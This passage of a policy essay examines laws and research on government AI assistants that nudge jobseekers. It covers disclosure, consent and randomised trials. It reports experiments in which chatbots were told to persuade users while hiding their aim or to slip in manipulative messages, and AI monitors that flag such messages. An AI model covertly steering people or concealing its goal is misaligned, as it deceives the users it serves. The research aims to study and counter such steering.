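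Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He is writing about therapy chatbots, where the danger is greater, and the Commission does count cumulative effects when it assesses harm. But he is probably right that such harm is hard to prove. If an assistant gently discourages a jobseeker for six months, no single message will look harmful enough for her to complain about.

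Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public bodies.

### The duty to say that it is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that this duty has been in force since 2 August 2026. The July amendments gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people.

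The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include public-service chatbots among their examples. A public body that builds its own chatbot and offers it under its own name counts as the provider. Users must be told that they are talking to an AI by the start of the first conversation. Putting this in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant", because that word can also describe a human.

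One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders when the risk is higher, for example when a chatbot gives financial or health advice, handles complaints or talks with vulnerable people. The examples don't include careers advice, although some jobseekers will belong to a vulnerable group. If the assistant can also act for the jobseeker, such as by emailing a college about a place, it has to tell the college that it is an AI and who it represents.

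But Article 50 does not require the department to tell her that it would like her to choose care work. The notice "You are chatting with an AI" would satisfy the article in all five cases described at the start, from the reminder to the personalised argument.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Goodwin reports that the July amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The high-risk list includes AI that assigns people to vocational training or assesses whether they qualify for public benefits. It would cover an assistant that allocates places on a training course, but probably not one that only describes courses.

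### When may a department use her records?

Data protection law restricts personalised persuasion more than the AI Act does, because it applies even when nobody is harmed. Britain kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after leaving the EU, so British and EU data protection laws are still similar.

A department needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Public bodies usually rely on their public task, which must have a foundation in law, and the use of the data must be necessary for that task. A department can easily defend using a parent's data to find courses that fit around the school day, since this is part of helping people into work, but it would find it harder to defend using the data to work out which argument a hesitant parent will find hardest to resist, because it could do its job without that. DWP has promised to tailor support with consent,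 but consent given to a public authority is suspect under the GDPR, and it is not valid if the jobseeker fears that saying no will affect her payments.

The law also limits how the department can reuse personal data. Suppose the jobseeker gave the department her child's age so that it could calculate her benefit. Before using it for something else, the department has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, what she would expect, how sensitive the data is and what could happen to her. It could probably use the information to suggest courses held during school hours, but probably not to make her feel guilty about staying unemployed.

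The law sets stricter rules for health records than for other personal data. To use them, a department must meet one of a short list of extra conditions, such as explicit consent or a need under social security law. If a claimant once told a benefits assessor about her depression, the department may be able to use that information to adjust her job-search requirements. But it would struggle to find a condition that lets the assistant use it to time messages for days when she is likely to feel low.

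Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, makes some reuse of personal data easier. It lists purposes that automatically count as compatible with the one the data was collected for, including preventing crime, collecting tax and safeguarding vulnerable people. Persuading someone to retrain is not on the list, but ministers can add to it by regulation, and Parliament could authorise this kind of reuse in a separate law.

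Predicting what will persuade the jobseeker is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's preferences or behaviour. The department must tell her how it uses her data. She can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The stricter rules on automated decisions would help the jobseeker less. In the EU, people generally have a right not to face fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Britain's 2025 Act now permits most such decisions if people can find out about them, challenge them and ask for a human to step in. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health or other sensitive data. If software cut the jobseeker's benefit because she refused the care course, these rules would apply in both places. But when the assistant talks her into the course, she makes the decision herself.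 Her lawyers could still argue that the rules apply, because European data protection regulators accepted in 2018 that targeted advertising could have a significant enough effect if it used knowledge of people's vulnerabilities, but the argument would not be strong.

### Britain's register, equality duty and impartiality rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it does have the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithms used by government. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central departments to use it, with some exemptions, and encourages other public bodies to do so. The requirement is government policy, not statute. The government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a council's chatbot as an example of a tool that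 belongs on the register. A GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, listed 155 records in June 2026.

GOV.UK Chat is on the register. For each entry, departments fill in a form covering the tool's purpose, data, design, human oversight and risks. The form has no question specifically about which choices the department would like people to make. A department could therefore complete it honestly for a jobs assistant without mentioning that the assistant lists care work first.

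The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to give proper thought to discrimination and equality of opportunity in everything they do. If the assistant suggests care work mainly to women and lorry driving mainly to men, the department may have broken this duty, and possibly the ban on sex discrimination too. The department can't simply blame the supplier. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased, even though the manufacturer would not reveal how it had trained the system. But being unemployed or poor is not a protected characteristic, so steering all jobseekers towards equally unsuitable work would not be discrimination.

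Impartiality rules cover party politics. The Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of any party equally well and not to mislead ministers, Parliament or others. Government communications staff must also follow propriety rules, which say publicity should be objective and explanatory, not party political. Extra restrictions apply before elections. An assistant that called the government's skills guarantee "generous" six weeks before polling day would probably break these rules, but one that argued all year for care work probably wouldn't, because filling jobs in care homes is government business. Officials who break the rules can face discipline, but a jobseeker who notices a biased answer has no quick way to enforce them.

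### American limits on propaganda and federal AI

American law restricts government messages mainly by limiting what agencies can spend money on. *Propaganda* (2025), a report from Democratic Senator Schiff's office attacking the Trump administration, quotes the restriction, which forbids agencies to spend appropriated funds "for publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised them to. Laws of this kind go back to at least 1951. No statute defines propaganda, but in practice the restriction has covered self-aggrandisement, purely partisan material and covert propaganda, in which an agency hides that it is the source.

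The restriction applies however little an agency spends. Protect Democracy (2026), an American nonprofit, cites advice from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, that the restriction can cover even a single social media "like". A chatbot reply could therefore break it even if the reply costs a fraction of a cent.

It is hard to show that a message is propaganda. When the federal government shut down in 2025, a public health agency's website blamed a "Democrat-led government shutdown". Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, complained that this was illegal, but the test it quoted covers only messages that are completely political and "completely devoid of any connection with official functions". An assistant that describes a real training programme and credits the president for it would almost always have some connection with official functions. An assistant with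 the agency's name at the top isn't covert either, even if it hides which choice it is steering people towards.

The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds* (2015) explains that there are also limits on using federal money to influence Congress. An agency could violate these limits if its assistant ended a chat about training by asking the jobseeker to support a skills bill, but not if it only asked her to sign up for the course.

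In 2025 the White House budget office issued memoranda that set rules on AI for federal agencies. The April memorandum requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. A system that decides benefit claims would qualify. An assistant that recommends a course to a jobseeker might not, because the jobseeker makes the final choice. The European rules on automated decisions probably don't apply for the same reason.

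A second memorandum, from December 2025, carries out an executive order on "unbiased" AI. Language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see. This comes closer than most rules to regulating hidden steering, but it targets ideological bias, which would hardly include a preference for filling vacancies in care homes.

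### Is testing an assistant legally research?

Suppose an American agency shows half its users the care course first and half the bookkeeping course first, then counts enrolments. Under the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, this test is research if it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. If the agency only wants to improve its own service, the rule may not apply, and publishing the result afterwards does not by itself make the test research.

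Even if the trial counts as research, the Common Rule may exempt it, as it does many federal studies of public benefit and service programmes. The agency must list an exempt project publicly before it begins, but the rule doesn't require the jobseeker's consent. A university that works on the trial may still insist on its own ethics review, so two agencies could run the same experiment and only the one with an academic partner would have an independent committee review it first.

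The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, so a laboratory can study manipulative chatbots with volunteers. The European Commission says this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If the Irish department experiments on users of its live assistant, the Act's ban on manipulation and its duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI apply in full, as does data protection law. The Act's procedure for testing high-risk systems in the real world before launch generally requires informed consent, but it does not cover ordinary advice chatbots.

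Britain has no general law requiring ethics approval for social research. Research with NHS patients normally goes to an ethics committee, while a trial with jobseekers comes under the government's professional guidance for its researchers. A team that calls its experiment "product testing" may not consult that guidance.

### The forms of influence that the law misses

| Form of influence | Closest legal limit | What the department can probably still do |
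|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Data protection, if it uses personal data to choose whom to remind | Remind people only about the course it prefers |
| Ordering or default | AI Act, if significant harm is likely; equality law | List care work first for everyone, or tick it in advance |
| Framing | Rules against deception and misleading official statements | Choose the true facts that favour care work |
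| Argued persuasion | AI Act, if it is manipulative and harmful; rules on party politics | Keep making accurate arguments after she has said no |
| Personalised persuasion | Data protection, especially for health records | Use what she says in the chat |

None of the three systems has a rule that clearly covers the order in which an assistant lists options, or its use of arguments to persuade, when the facts are accurate, the aim is not party political and nobody suffers serious harm. European law bans pre-ticked boxes for consent to data use and for extra charges in online shops, but it has no general ban on them in a form that enrols someone on a public training course. The duty on large online platforms to explain how they rank what people see does not extend to a state assistant that ranks courses.

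The rules on personalised persuasion look stronger, but a department can avoid some of them by having the assistant ask questions. If the assistant may not look up why the jobseeker left her last job, it can ask her, "What didn't you like about it?" She will probably mention the night shifts. She would expect the assistant to use that answer to help her find work, so the department has little difficulty with purpose limitation. Two messages later, the assistant can use the same answer to argue for the care home with daytime shifts, and no rule clearly separates the two uses.

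## What should citizens be told, and what should they agree to?

A state assistant that tries to influence people should tell them that it is doing so and what it is trying to get them to do. EU law requires it only to say that it is an AI, which does little to protect anyone. Consent is harder to get right than disclosure, because many people misunderstand the notices they see, and a jobseeker, for example, may be afraid to refuse.

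A department could tell the jobseeker four separate things:

1. She is talking to an AI: "You are chatting with an AI system."
2. It is trying to influence her: "This assistant may try to change your mind."
3. It has a particular aim: "The department would like more people to train for care work."
4. It is using data about her: "This suggestion takes account of your child's age and why you left your last job."

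A citizen who knows only that the assistant is an AI may take it for a neutral search tool. If she knows that it may try to change her mind but not in which direction, she can't tell which answers to doubt. Michaelsen (2024) argues in *Transparency and nudging* that disclosure protects people from manipulation only if they know both that a nudge is present and what it is for.

### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

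With defaults, at least, governments don't seem to face a stark choice between being honest and getting results. They would face that choice if nudges "typically work best in the dark", as the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), American volunteers filled in a practice version of a form that sets out which treatments they would want if they were dying. Some forms had answers already ticked in favour of comfort, and others in favour of prolonging life. When people did not know about the defaults, 46.9% of those with the comfort default chose comfort over particular treatments, compared with 30.2% of those with the other default, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who first got an explanation of the defaults, the gap was about 10 points.

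The researchers explained the defaults to the remaining volunteers afterwards and gave everyone a second form with nothing ticked. Among those told only after their first answers, the gap was still 11 points. So if the jobseeker's application opens with the care course already selected, an "are you sure?" screen at the end would probably undo only part of the effect. The choices in the study were hypothetical, and the volunteers were unusually well educated. Earlier research found larger default effects among poorer people, so jobseekers might be more affected than the volunteers.

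In a Dutch experiment reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students €10 each and asked how much of it they would give to a climate fund.

| What the students saw | Average gift |
|---|---|
| An empty box | €1.67 |
| A button suggesting €8 | €3.24 |
| The button, with a note that it might influence them | €2.49 |
| The button, with a note that it was there to encourage larger gifts | €2.92 |
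| The button, with both notes | €2.85 |

None of the notes made a statistically significant difference to the gifts. But each group had only about 40 students, so the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is roughly €1.30 either way. Students who got the note about influence gave €0.75 less on average, almost half the default's effect, and the experiment was too small to show whether that was due to chance.

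Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 on a scale close to Cohen's d. The difference disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge, and estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from slightly below zero to 0.40. Some of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which is itself a form of persuasion. It seems safe to conclude that disclosing a default doesn't usually stop it from working, but not that disclosure makes it more effective.

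There is far less evidence about nudges other than defaults, which supplied 88% of the effects in that analysis. Only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, a 2021 review by two of the same researchers, Hendrik Bruns and Yavor Paunov, had already argued for openness. It distinguished eight types of transparency, and studies that disclose different things are hard to compare.

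Michaelsen describes one exception, an experiment in which disclosing a default cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

A more basic problem, he adds, is that many participants don't take in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could pick out its content from a short list of answers. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed that an option was already selected, and a sentence pointing this out raised the share only to almost 60%. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had mentioned. If people with and without the disclosure are both partly aware of the nudge, it isn't surprising that they behave alike.

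Researchers have rarely tested telling people which of their data a nudge uses. In *Being transparent about personalization* (2026), 200 people shopped in a mock supermarket app that prompted them when they put something unhealthy in the basket. Neither personalising the prompts nor disclosing the personalisation led to healthier choices, and disclosure didn't make people feel less free or more irritated. Because personalising the prompts didn't make them more effective, the experiment can't show whether disclosure would weaken a personal appeal that worked, such as one about a jobseeker's school-age child.

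### What does an AI label do?

A label that says only "AI" does not seem to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label.

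The arguments moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8, so it could have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it, so people had not missed it. The messages were single texts about policies on which few people had firm views, so the result may not hold for a long chat.

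Other research on AI labels looks less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far opinions moved, which matters more here.

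Even a label that hints at a chatbot's motive may not reduce its influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an ebook to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. With an ordinary search engine, people chose a promoted book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted those books, they chose one 61.2% of the time. Adding the word "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce that figure.

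People may be so used to seeing "Sponsored" that they ignore it. Those who notice it learn that somebody paid, but not that the chatbot is trying to sell the book. "Government service" at the top of a jobs assistant would be accurate, but the jobseeker likewise couldn't work out from it that the department would rather she chose care work.

### Telling people what the assistant wants

Disclosure works better when it reveals the AI's aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that was instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that it was doing so. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. Others saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

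This was a demanding test, because the researchers used the most persuasive instructions from the 2025 study of 77,000 people and chose issues on which chatbots had been relatively successful. The notice was also unusually frank. Few departments would tell citizens "we told the assistant not to reveal this", and a vaguer notice might work less well.

A more general warning can help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which some people read a warning before a political chat that companies and others can instruct an AI to persuade, and that its answers may be one-sided. In the second study, another version also included which side the model would take. The general warning takes little effort to adopt, since the same few sentences would work for any assistant.

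Disclosure mostly leaves a default's effect intact, probably because knowing why a box is ticked doesn't make it any easier to untick. It would weaken an argument more, probably because an argument depends on the listener trusting the person who chose the facts. If the jobseeker knows that the department wants more carers, she has a reason to ask what it left out.

### Warnings during the chat

Citizens may have forgotten a notice on the first screen by the time the assistant tries to influence them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that appear when they are needed. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that slipped in ten manipulative messages. In one, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the one next to it. A second AI model monitored the chat, and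 when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog on the screen barked and showed a short message.

Without a warning, people followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. With the barking dog, this fell to 53.7%. A version that made people write a reply before continuing did no better, although the researchers had expected it to be the most effective. Briefings before the chat had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. This result therefore conflicts less with the studies of political chats than it first appears to.

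The warnings helped, but people still followed more than half of the bad suggestions. They also rarely recognised manipulation for themselves. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was among the hardest to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and went along with it 77% of the time. In the ebook experiments, when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

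Software can't be relied on to find hidden aims either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice about careers, money, relationships and similar subjects. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or helpful. The researchers then ran four existing methods for spotting manipulation on the transcripts, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models used to predict the change directly did better, but their predictions correlated only moderately with the actual change, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

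A scan that finds no manipulative language doesn't show that a department's assistant leaves people's choices alone. A jobseeker can't be expected to notice a hidden preference in the assistant's answers. The people who write the assistant's instructions know its purpose, so they should be the ones to disclose it.

### Cheap to disclose, but weak protection

Suppose the care course is already selected on the form, and a sentence beside it explains why. If just as many people enrol as before, the department can't defend secrecy by saying that openness would stop the nudge from working. But the explanation hasn't protected jobseekers from the nudge either, because they are just as likely to end up on the course.

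People may have understood the sentence and been happy to follow the suggestion, which would make the nudge much easier to justify morally, or they may never have taken it in. Enrolment figures would look the same either way, but the low comprehension scores make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Before a department treats continued enrolment as agreement, it should at least ask people whether they knew that the box was ticked and why it was.

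Telling citizens about a nudge is worthwhile even if it changes nobody's choice. If the department publishes the nudge's aim, journalists, MPs and claimants' charities can object to it. Openness may also protect the department. Michaelsen reports that in some experiments people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out afterwards, whereas telling them beforehand generally did little harm. A jobseeker who later discovers that the assistant was steering her may also stop believing what it tells her about her payments.

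Disclosure protects people better against argued persuasion than against other nudges, which also makes it a bigger obstacle for the department. If a clear notice makes the assistant less persuasive, officials who want to fill places on the course have a reason to make the notice vague. "This service may highlight opportunities in your area" would pass as a disclosure without warning people that the assistant will try to persuade them. Someone outside the team responsible for the enrolment target should approve the wording.

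### Who agrees, and to what?

The simplest kind of consent is opting in to the service and its use of conversation data, as people do with GOV.UK Chat. That is reasonable for a tool that only answers questions. But a jobseeker who lets the government store her messages hasn't thereby agreed to let it argue with her about care work. Consent can also go out of date. Users told GDS that Chat already felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, and GDS has left room in the design for expansion. If an assistant gains memory or starts giving advice, consent given a year earlier doesn't cover the change.

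Opting in to nudges is more specific. The assistant could ask, "Would you like a reminder before applications close?" and do nothing unless she says yes. This respects her choice, but nudges are worthwhile because they reach many people, and opting in loses most of that reach. Suppose a reminder raises enrolment by 2.5 percentage points among the people who get it. If 30% switch it on and it works equally well for them, enrolment across all jobseekers rises by 0.75 points. If everybody gets it unless they object, and 90% stay in, enrolment rises by 2.25 points. The people who never get round to switching reminders on may also be the ones who forget deadlines.

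An opt-out keeps that reach, but as with any default, people may accept it without noticing. If only 60% of people notice that a box is ticked even when a sentence points it out, the silence of the other 40% can't count as agreement. An opt-out seems acceptable when the nudge helps people with something they have already asked for and a mistake would do them little harm, such as a reminder about an appointment they booked. It is a poor basis for trying to change someone's mind about a career.

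Individuals have no opportunity to consent to some kinds of influence. For example, the assistant has to list one course first, and it would be absurd to ask the user to consent to the order of a list before seeing it. Collective consent makes more sense here, through Parliament or a citizens' panel like the mini-publics that Colin-Jaeger and Dold suggest. People accept speed limits and taxes on this basis, without each agreeing to them individually.

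Most voters are not unemployed and might readily approve of steering people who are, so a panel should include many people who would have to use the assistant.

### Can a jobseeker say no?

The "My Strengths" test of 2013 shows how consent can fail in a jobcentre. A jobseeker whose letter threatened her benefits had no reason to think she could refuse the test, whatever officials later told reporters.

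The jobseeker's consent is free only if refusing does her no harm and she has good reason to believe that. Telling her on screen that "this is optional" isn't enough if her work coach can read the transcript. The department would have to keep her refusals out of the system used to decide penalties, and let an outside body check that it does. She should also be able to report her earnings and ask about her payments without agreeing to anything else, and to change her mind later without giving a reason.

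A work coach may have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a claimant turns down training that the rules oblige her to consider, since claimants accept duties in return for benefits. A named official should tell her about the requirement, what happens if she refuses and how to appeal. If an assistant mixes requirements with friendly suggestions, she might obey a suggestion out of fear or ignore a requirement because it sounded optional.

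A department should need more proof of free consent when a nudge could do more harm. Shen and colleagues list three things that can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong: the person is vulnerable, the action is hard to reverse, or one side has much more power than the other. The benefits office always has much more power than a jobseeker, who may well be short of money too. She can ignore a reminder without losing anything, but if she turns down a bookkeeping place to start the care course, she may not get that place back.

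### What can public approval justify?

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues cite surveys in which solid majorities of Europeans and Americans supported nudges, with more support for open nudges than for hidden ones. Michaelsen's review finds the same preference in other surveys. In one, people preferred a policy of telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan to one of enrolling them automatically.

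These surveys ask people to judge a description of a nudge. When researchers actually nudge people and then ask how they feel, the preference for openness is much less clear. In several such experiments, disclosure made no difference to how free or satisfied people felt.

Support for government AI depends on the use and on whether people have seen it. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) tested about 5,000 people in Britain, who looked up answers about health and renting on government web pages with or without a chatbot. Of those without one, 63% thought the government should use AI to help provide information on problems like these, compared with between 72% and 77% of those who had a chatbot on the page. Support was just as high with a chatbot that flagged the risks of AI as with the same design without the warning.

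However, people who had a chatbot on the page got fewer answers right overall than people who didn't, and only about 40% of them had sent it a message. Those who used it scored better, but they may have been the more careful participants anyway. The group as a whole still became keener on the chatbot, so a department that relied on the approval figure alone would have concluded that it was a success.

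Opinion also varied by service. One person in five thought no public service should use AI chatbots, half ruled them out for legal services, and a third ruled them out for interactions with government. These findings all date from November 2023, when far fewer people had used such tools.

A department can use survey approval to judge whether a policy is likely to cause outrage and which uses worry people most. Low approval is a good reason to investigate a plan before launching it. But survey approval can't replace the jobseeker's own consent, because 77% of the public can't agree on behalf of someone in the other 23%. The BIT survey also asked about providing information, so its results don't show support for an assistant that argues for a particular course of action.

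### A scheme for the five forms of influence

Stronger influence calls for a clearer notice and more specific consent. For the jobseeker, that could work as follows.

| Form of influence | What the assistant discloses | Who agrees, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Why she is getting it and how to stop it | She switches it on, for courses she has looked at |
| Ordering or default | The rule behind the order, in one line above the list | Parliament or a panel approves the rule; she can re-sort the list, and no course comes ready ticked |
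| Framing | The same figures for every course, good and bad, with their source | Parliament or a panel approves the rule; she can ask for the figures alone |
| Argued persuasion | The department's aim, before it begins and again if she returns to the subject | She says yes each time, and a no ends it |
| Personalised persuasion | The aim and every fact about her that it will use | She approves each fact separately; benefit and health records are off limits |

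The assistant could still use her benefit records to find suitable courses, if she agrees to that.

Argued persuasion needs the most careful wording. Before the assistant makes any case for care work, the screen could read:

> You are chatting with an AI system run by the employment department. The department would like more people to train for care work, because local care homes are short of staff. Would you like to hear the case for the care course? The assistant will try to persuade you, and it will also tell you about the drawbacks. It will use only what you tell it for this purpose. Your payments will not change if you say no, and your work coach will not see your answer.
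>
> **Yes, make the case** / **No, just show me the courses**

The notice states the aim before the offer, so that she knows whose interests are involved when she decides. It doesn't describe care work as rewarding, because a disclosure can itself be a nudge. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the message disclosing a default seemed to change behaviour at least as much as the default did. The two buttons should be the same size and colour. If she says yes, a short line reading "The department would like you to consider this course" should stay on the screen throughout, since the watchdog experiment suggests that timing matters.

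The promises about payments and the work coach have to be true. If the department can't keep them, it shouldn't make the offer.

A critic could accept every line of this notice and still reject the scheme because it gives the department permission to persuade. The jobseeker might tap "yes" because she is tired, or curious, or doesn't quite believe the sentence about her work coach. If she later regrets the course, the department can point to her recorded consent and say she was warned, even though the research suggests that many people misread such notices and that warnings leave much of the influence in place. The critic would conclude that the notice protects the department better than it protects her, and that an office that can cut her income shouldn't be persuading her at all.

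This objection seems right about personalised persuasion. She can ask for help with school hours or night shifts without letting the department use those details to overcome her doubts, so she would lose very little if the department never built that feature. The objection is weaker against persuasion by argument when she has asked for it. Some people want to hear the best case for a job they had ruled out, and refusing to give it would be paternalistic too. But the department could serve them by answering when they ask what is good about care work, without showing everybody a screen that invites them to be persuaded. That would reach fewer people, and the department would have far fewer consent records to use to deflect criticism.

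## How should a nudging assistant be tested before and during use?

A department should test a nudging assistant in a randomised trial before launch, then keep measuring its effects for as long as it runs. Both are harder than with a letter. A trial of two letters shows which wording works better because the words are fixed. An assistant writes something new for each jobseeker, so a trial can only test a model and its instructions, along with whatever replies they happen to produce. The supplier may also replace the model before the trial ends. People choose whether to open the chat and how long to stay, and the keenest tend to stay longest, which makes it harder to isolate the assistant's effect.

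Randomising is easier, though, because software controls who sees what. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) therefore tells departments to consider experiments before other methods. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also calls a randomised trial the most robust way to measure an AI tool's effects.

Most testing so far has looked at assistants' answers, not at what people do after reading them. GDS checks GOV.UK Chat with automated scoring, expert reading of conversation logs and live monitoring, all of which assess the quality and safety of replies. According to a World Bank blog post, evaluation of AI tools "too often focuses on technical performance alone".

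In a hypothetical case in the Treasury's guidance, evaluators test a government chatbot's accuracy and compare satisfaction scores and helpline calls before and after launch. Those comparisons might show whether the chatbot saves time, but they would not show whether jobseekers had started choosing care work over bookkeeping.

### Before anyone is nudged

The department should first register what the nudge is for and how it will judge success. Suppose the assistant asks jobseekers who enquire about training to pick a day to fill in their application. The aim might be to get more people into training, and the main outcome might be the share who start any publicly funded course within three months. If the department chooses the outcome after seeing the results, it can pick whichever of clicks, applications and enrolments went up. The department should also commit in the plan to counting who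 chose which course, in case the assistant steers people towards care work without anybody intending it.

British departments already have to list every evaluation on a public website, the Evaluation Registry, before they collect any data. In *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research (TIGER)*, official guidance from May 2026, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink explain that an entry needs little more than a title, a type, a short description and expected dates, and that departments can keep the detailed plan in their own files. They warn that publishing the plan may be impractical if the policy keeps changing, and poor value for a small evaluation. However, they want more openness for high-profile policies and novel methods, and an assistant that steers benefit claimants qualifies on both counts. Publishing the plan takes some staff time, and it lets critics attack the aim before the department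 has any results to defend it with.

An ethics committee from outside the team should then review the plan. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's manual on evaluation, lists "avoiding manipulation or deception" among the duties to participants. That duty is awkward when the trial is testing a nudge, and a team with an enrolment target is badly placed to judge whether its nudge manipulates or deceives people. The committee should include people who have claimed benefits. Review can add weeks or months, so the committee could give a single approval covering routine trials, such as tests of reminder wording.

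The comparison group should get the best letter or leaflet the department has. If that group gets no message, the assistant can look effective only because it told people that a course existed. In the HPV trial in three countries, the chatbot did better than no message but not better than the official leaflet. A third group should get the same assistant with the nudge switched off. If this neutral assistant gets as many people onto courses, the department has no reason to steer anyone. Adding the third group makes the trial 50% larger, and the department has to accept that a leaflet may work better than its new assistant.

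### Counting everyone, and counting what they do

The analysis should include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they opened the chat. Suppose a department offers the assistant to 12,000 jobseekers and sends a letter to another 12,000, and 2,100 people in each group (17.5%) start a course. The assistant was no more effective than the letter on average. But if 3,000 people opened the chat and 900 of them started a course, counting only those people would give the assistant a 30% success rate. They were keener to begin with, and only 1,200 of the 9,000 who didn't open the chat started a course.

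Counting everyone in the group dilutes any real effect, since many of them never saw the nudge. The software could instead assign people when they ask about training, so nearly everyone in the trial gets the version meant for them. This works well for comparing a nudging assistant with a neutral one, but it can't show whether an assistant gets more people into training than a letter does, because it leaves out everyone who never asked.

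Whichever method the department uses, it should measure what people do, because changes in opinion can be a poor guide to changes in action. For training, it should use college attendance records. This reduces privacy, since someone has to match the records to the list of who was in which group. An analyst outside the benefits office could do the matching with names removed, and would not need to see any of the conversations.

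The department should check again after several months, because most of AI's effect on opinions fades in that time. For a six-week course, it should check who finished at the end of the course and who has a job six months later. A full answer could take most of a year. In the meantime, the department could offer the nudge to only some users and keep comparing them with the rest.

### How many people does a trial need?

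Suppose 17.5% of jobseekers start a course after the department's best letter, and the department wants to know whether the assistant raises this to 18.9%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. By convention, a trial should have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. It should also have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The bell curve turns these two requirements into the numbers 0.84 and 1.96, and the calculation is:

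(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.175 × 0.825 + 0.189 × 0.811) ÷ 0.014² ≈ 11,900

So the trial needs about 12,000 people in each group. The two products in the middle of the formula give the expected chance variation in each group. The formula divides by the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

| What the trial should detect | People in each group | Total for two groups |
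|---|---|---|
| A rise of 1.4 pp | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| A rise of 0.7 pp, e.g. if half the group uses a chat that adds 1.4 pp | 47,000 | 94,000 |
| A rise of 0.49 pp, the average for nudges in work and education | 95,000 | 190,000 |
| A fall of 1.4 pp among a tenth of users | 112,000 | 224,000 |

Even the smallest of these trials needs about three times as many people as had used GOV.UK Chat by its public launch. A small service could run the trial for longer or share it with other areas, but it should not run a trial with 1,000 people and report that the nudge "showed no effect". Blumenau and colleagues point out that trials this small can lead a government to drop policies that work.

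### Looking for harm in a small group

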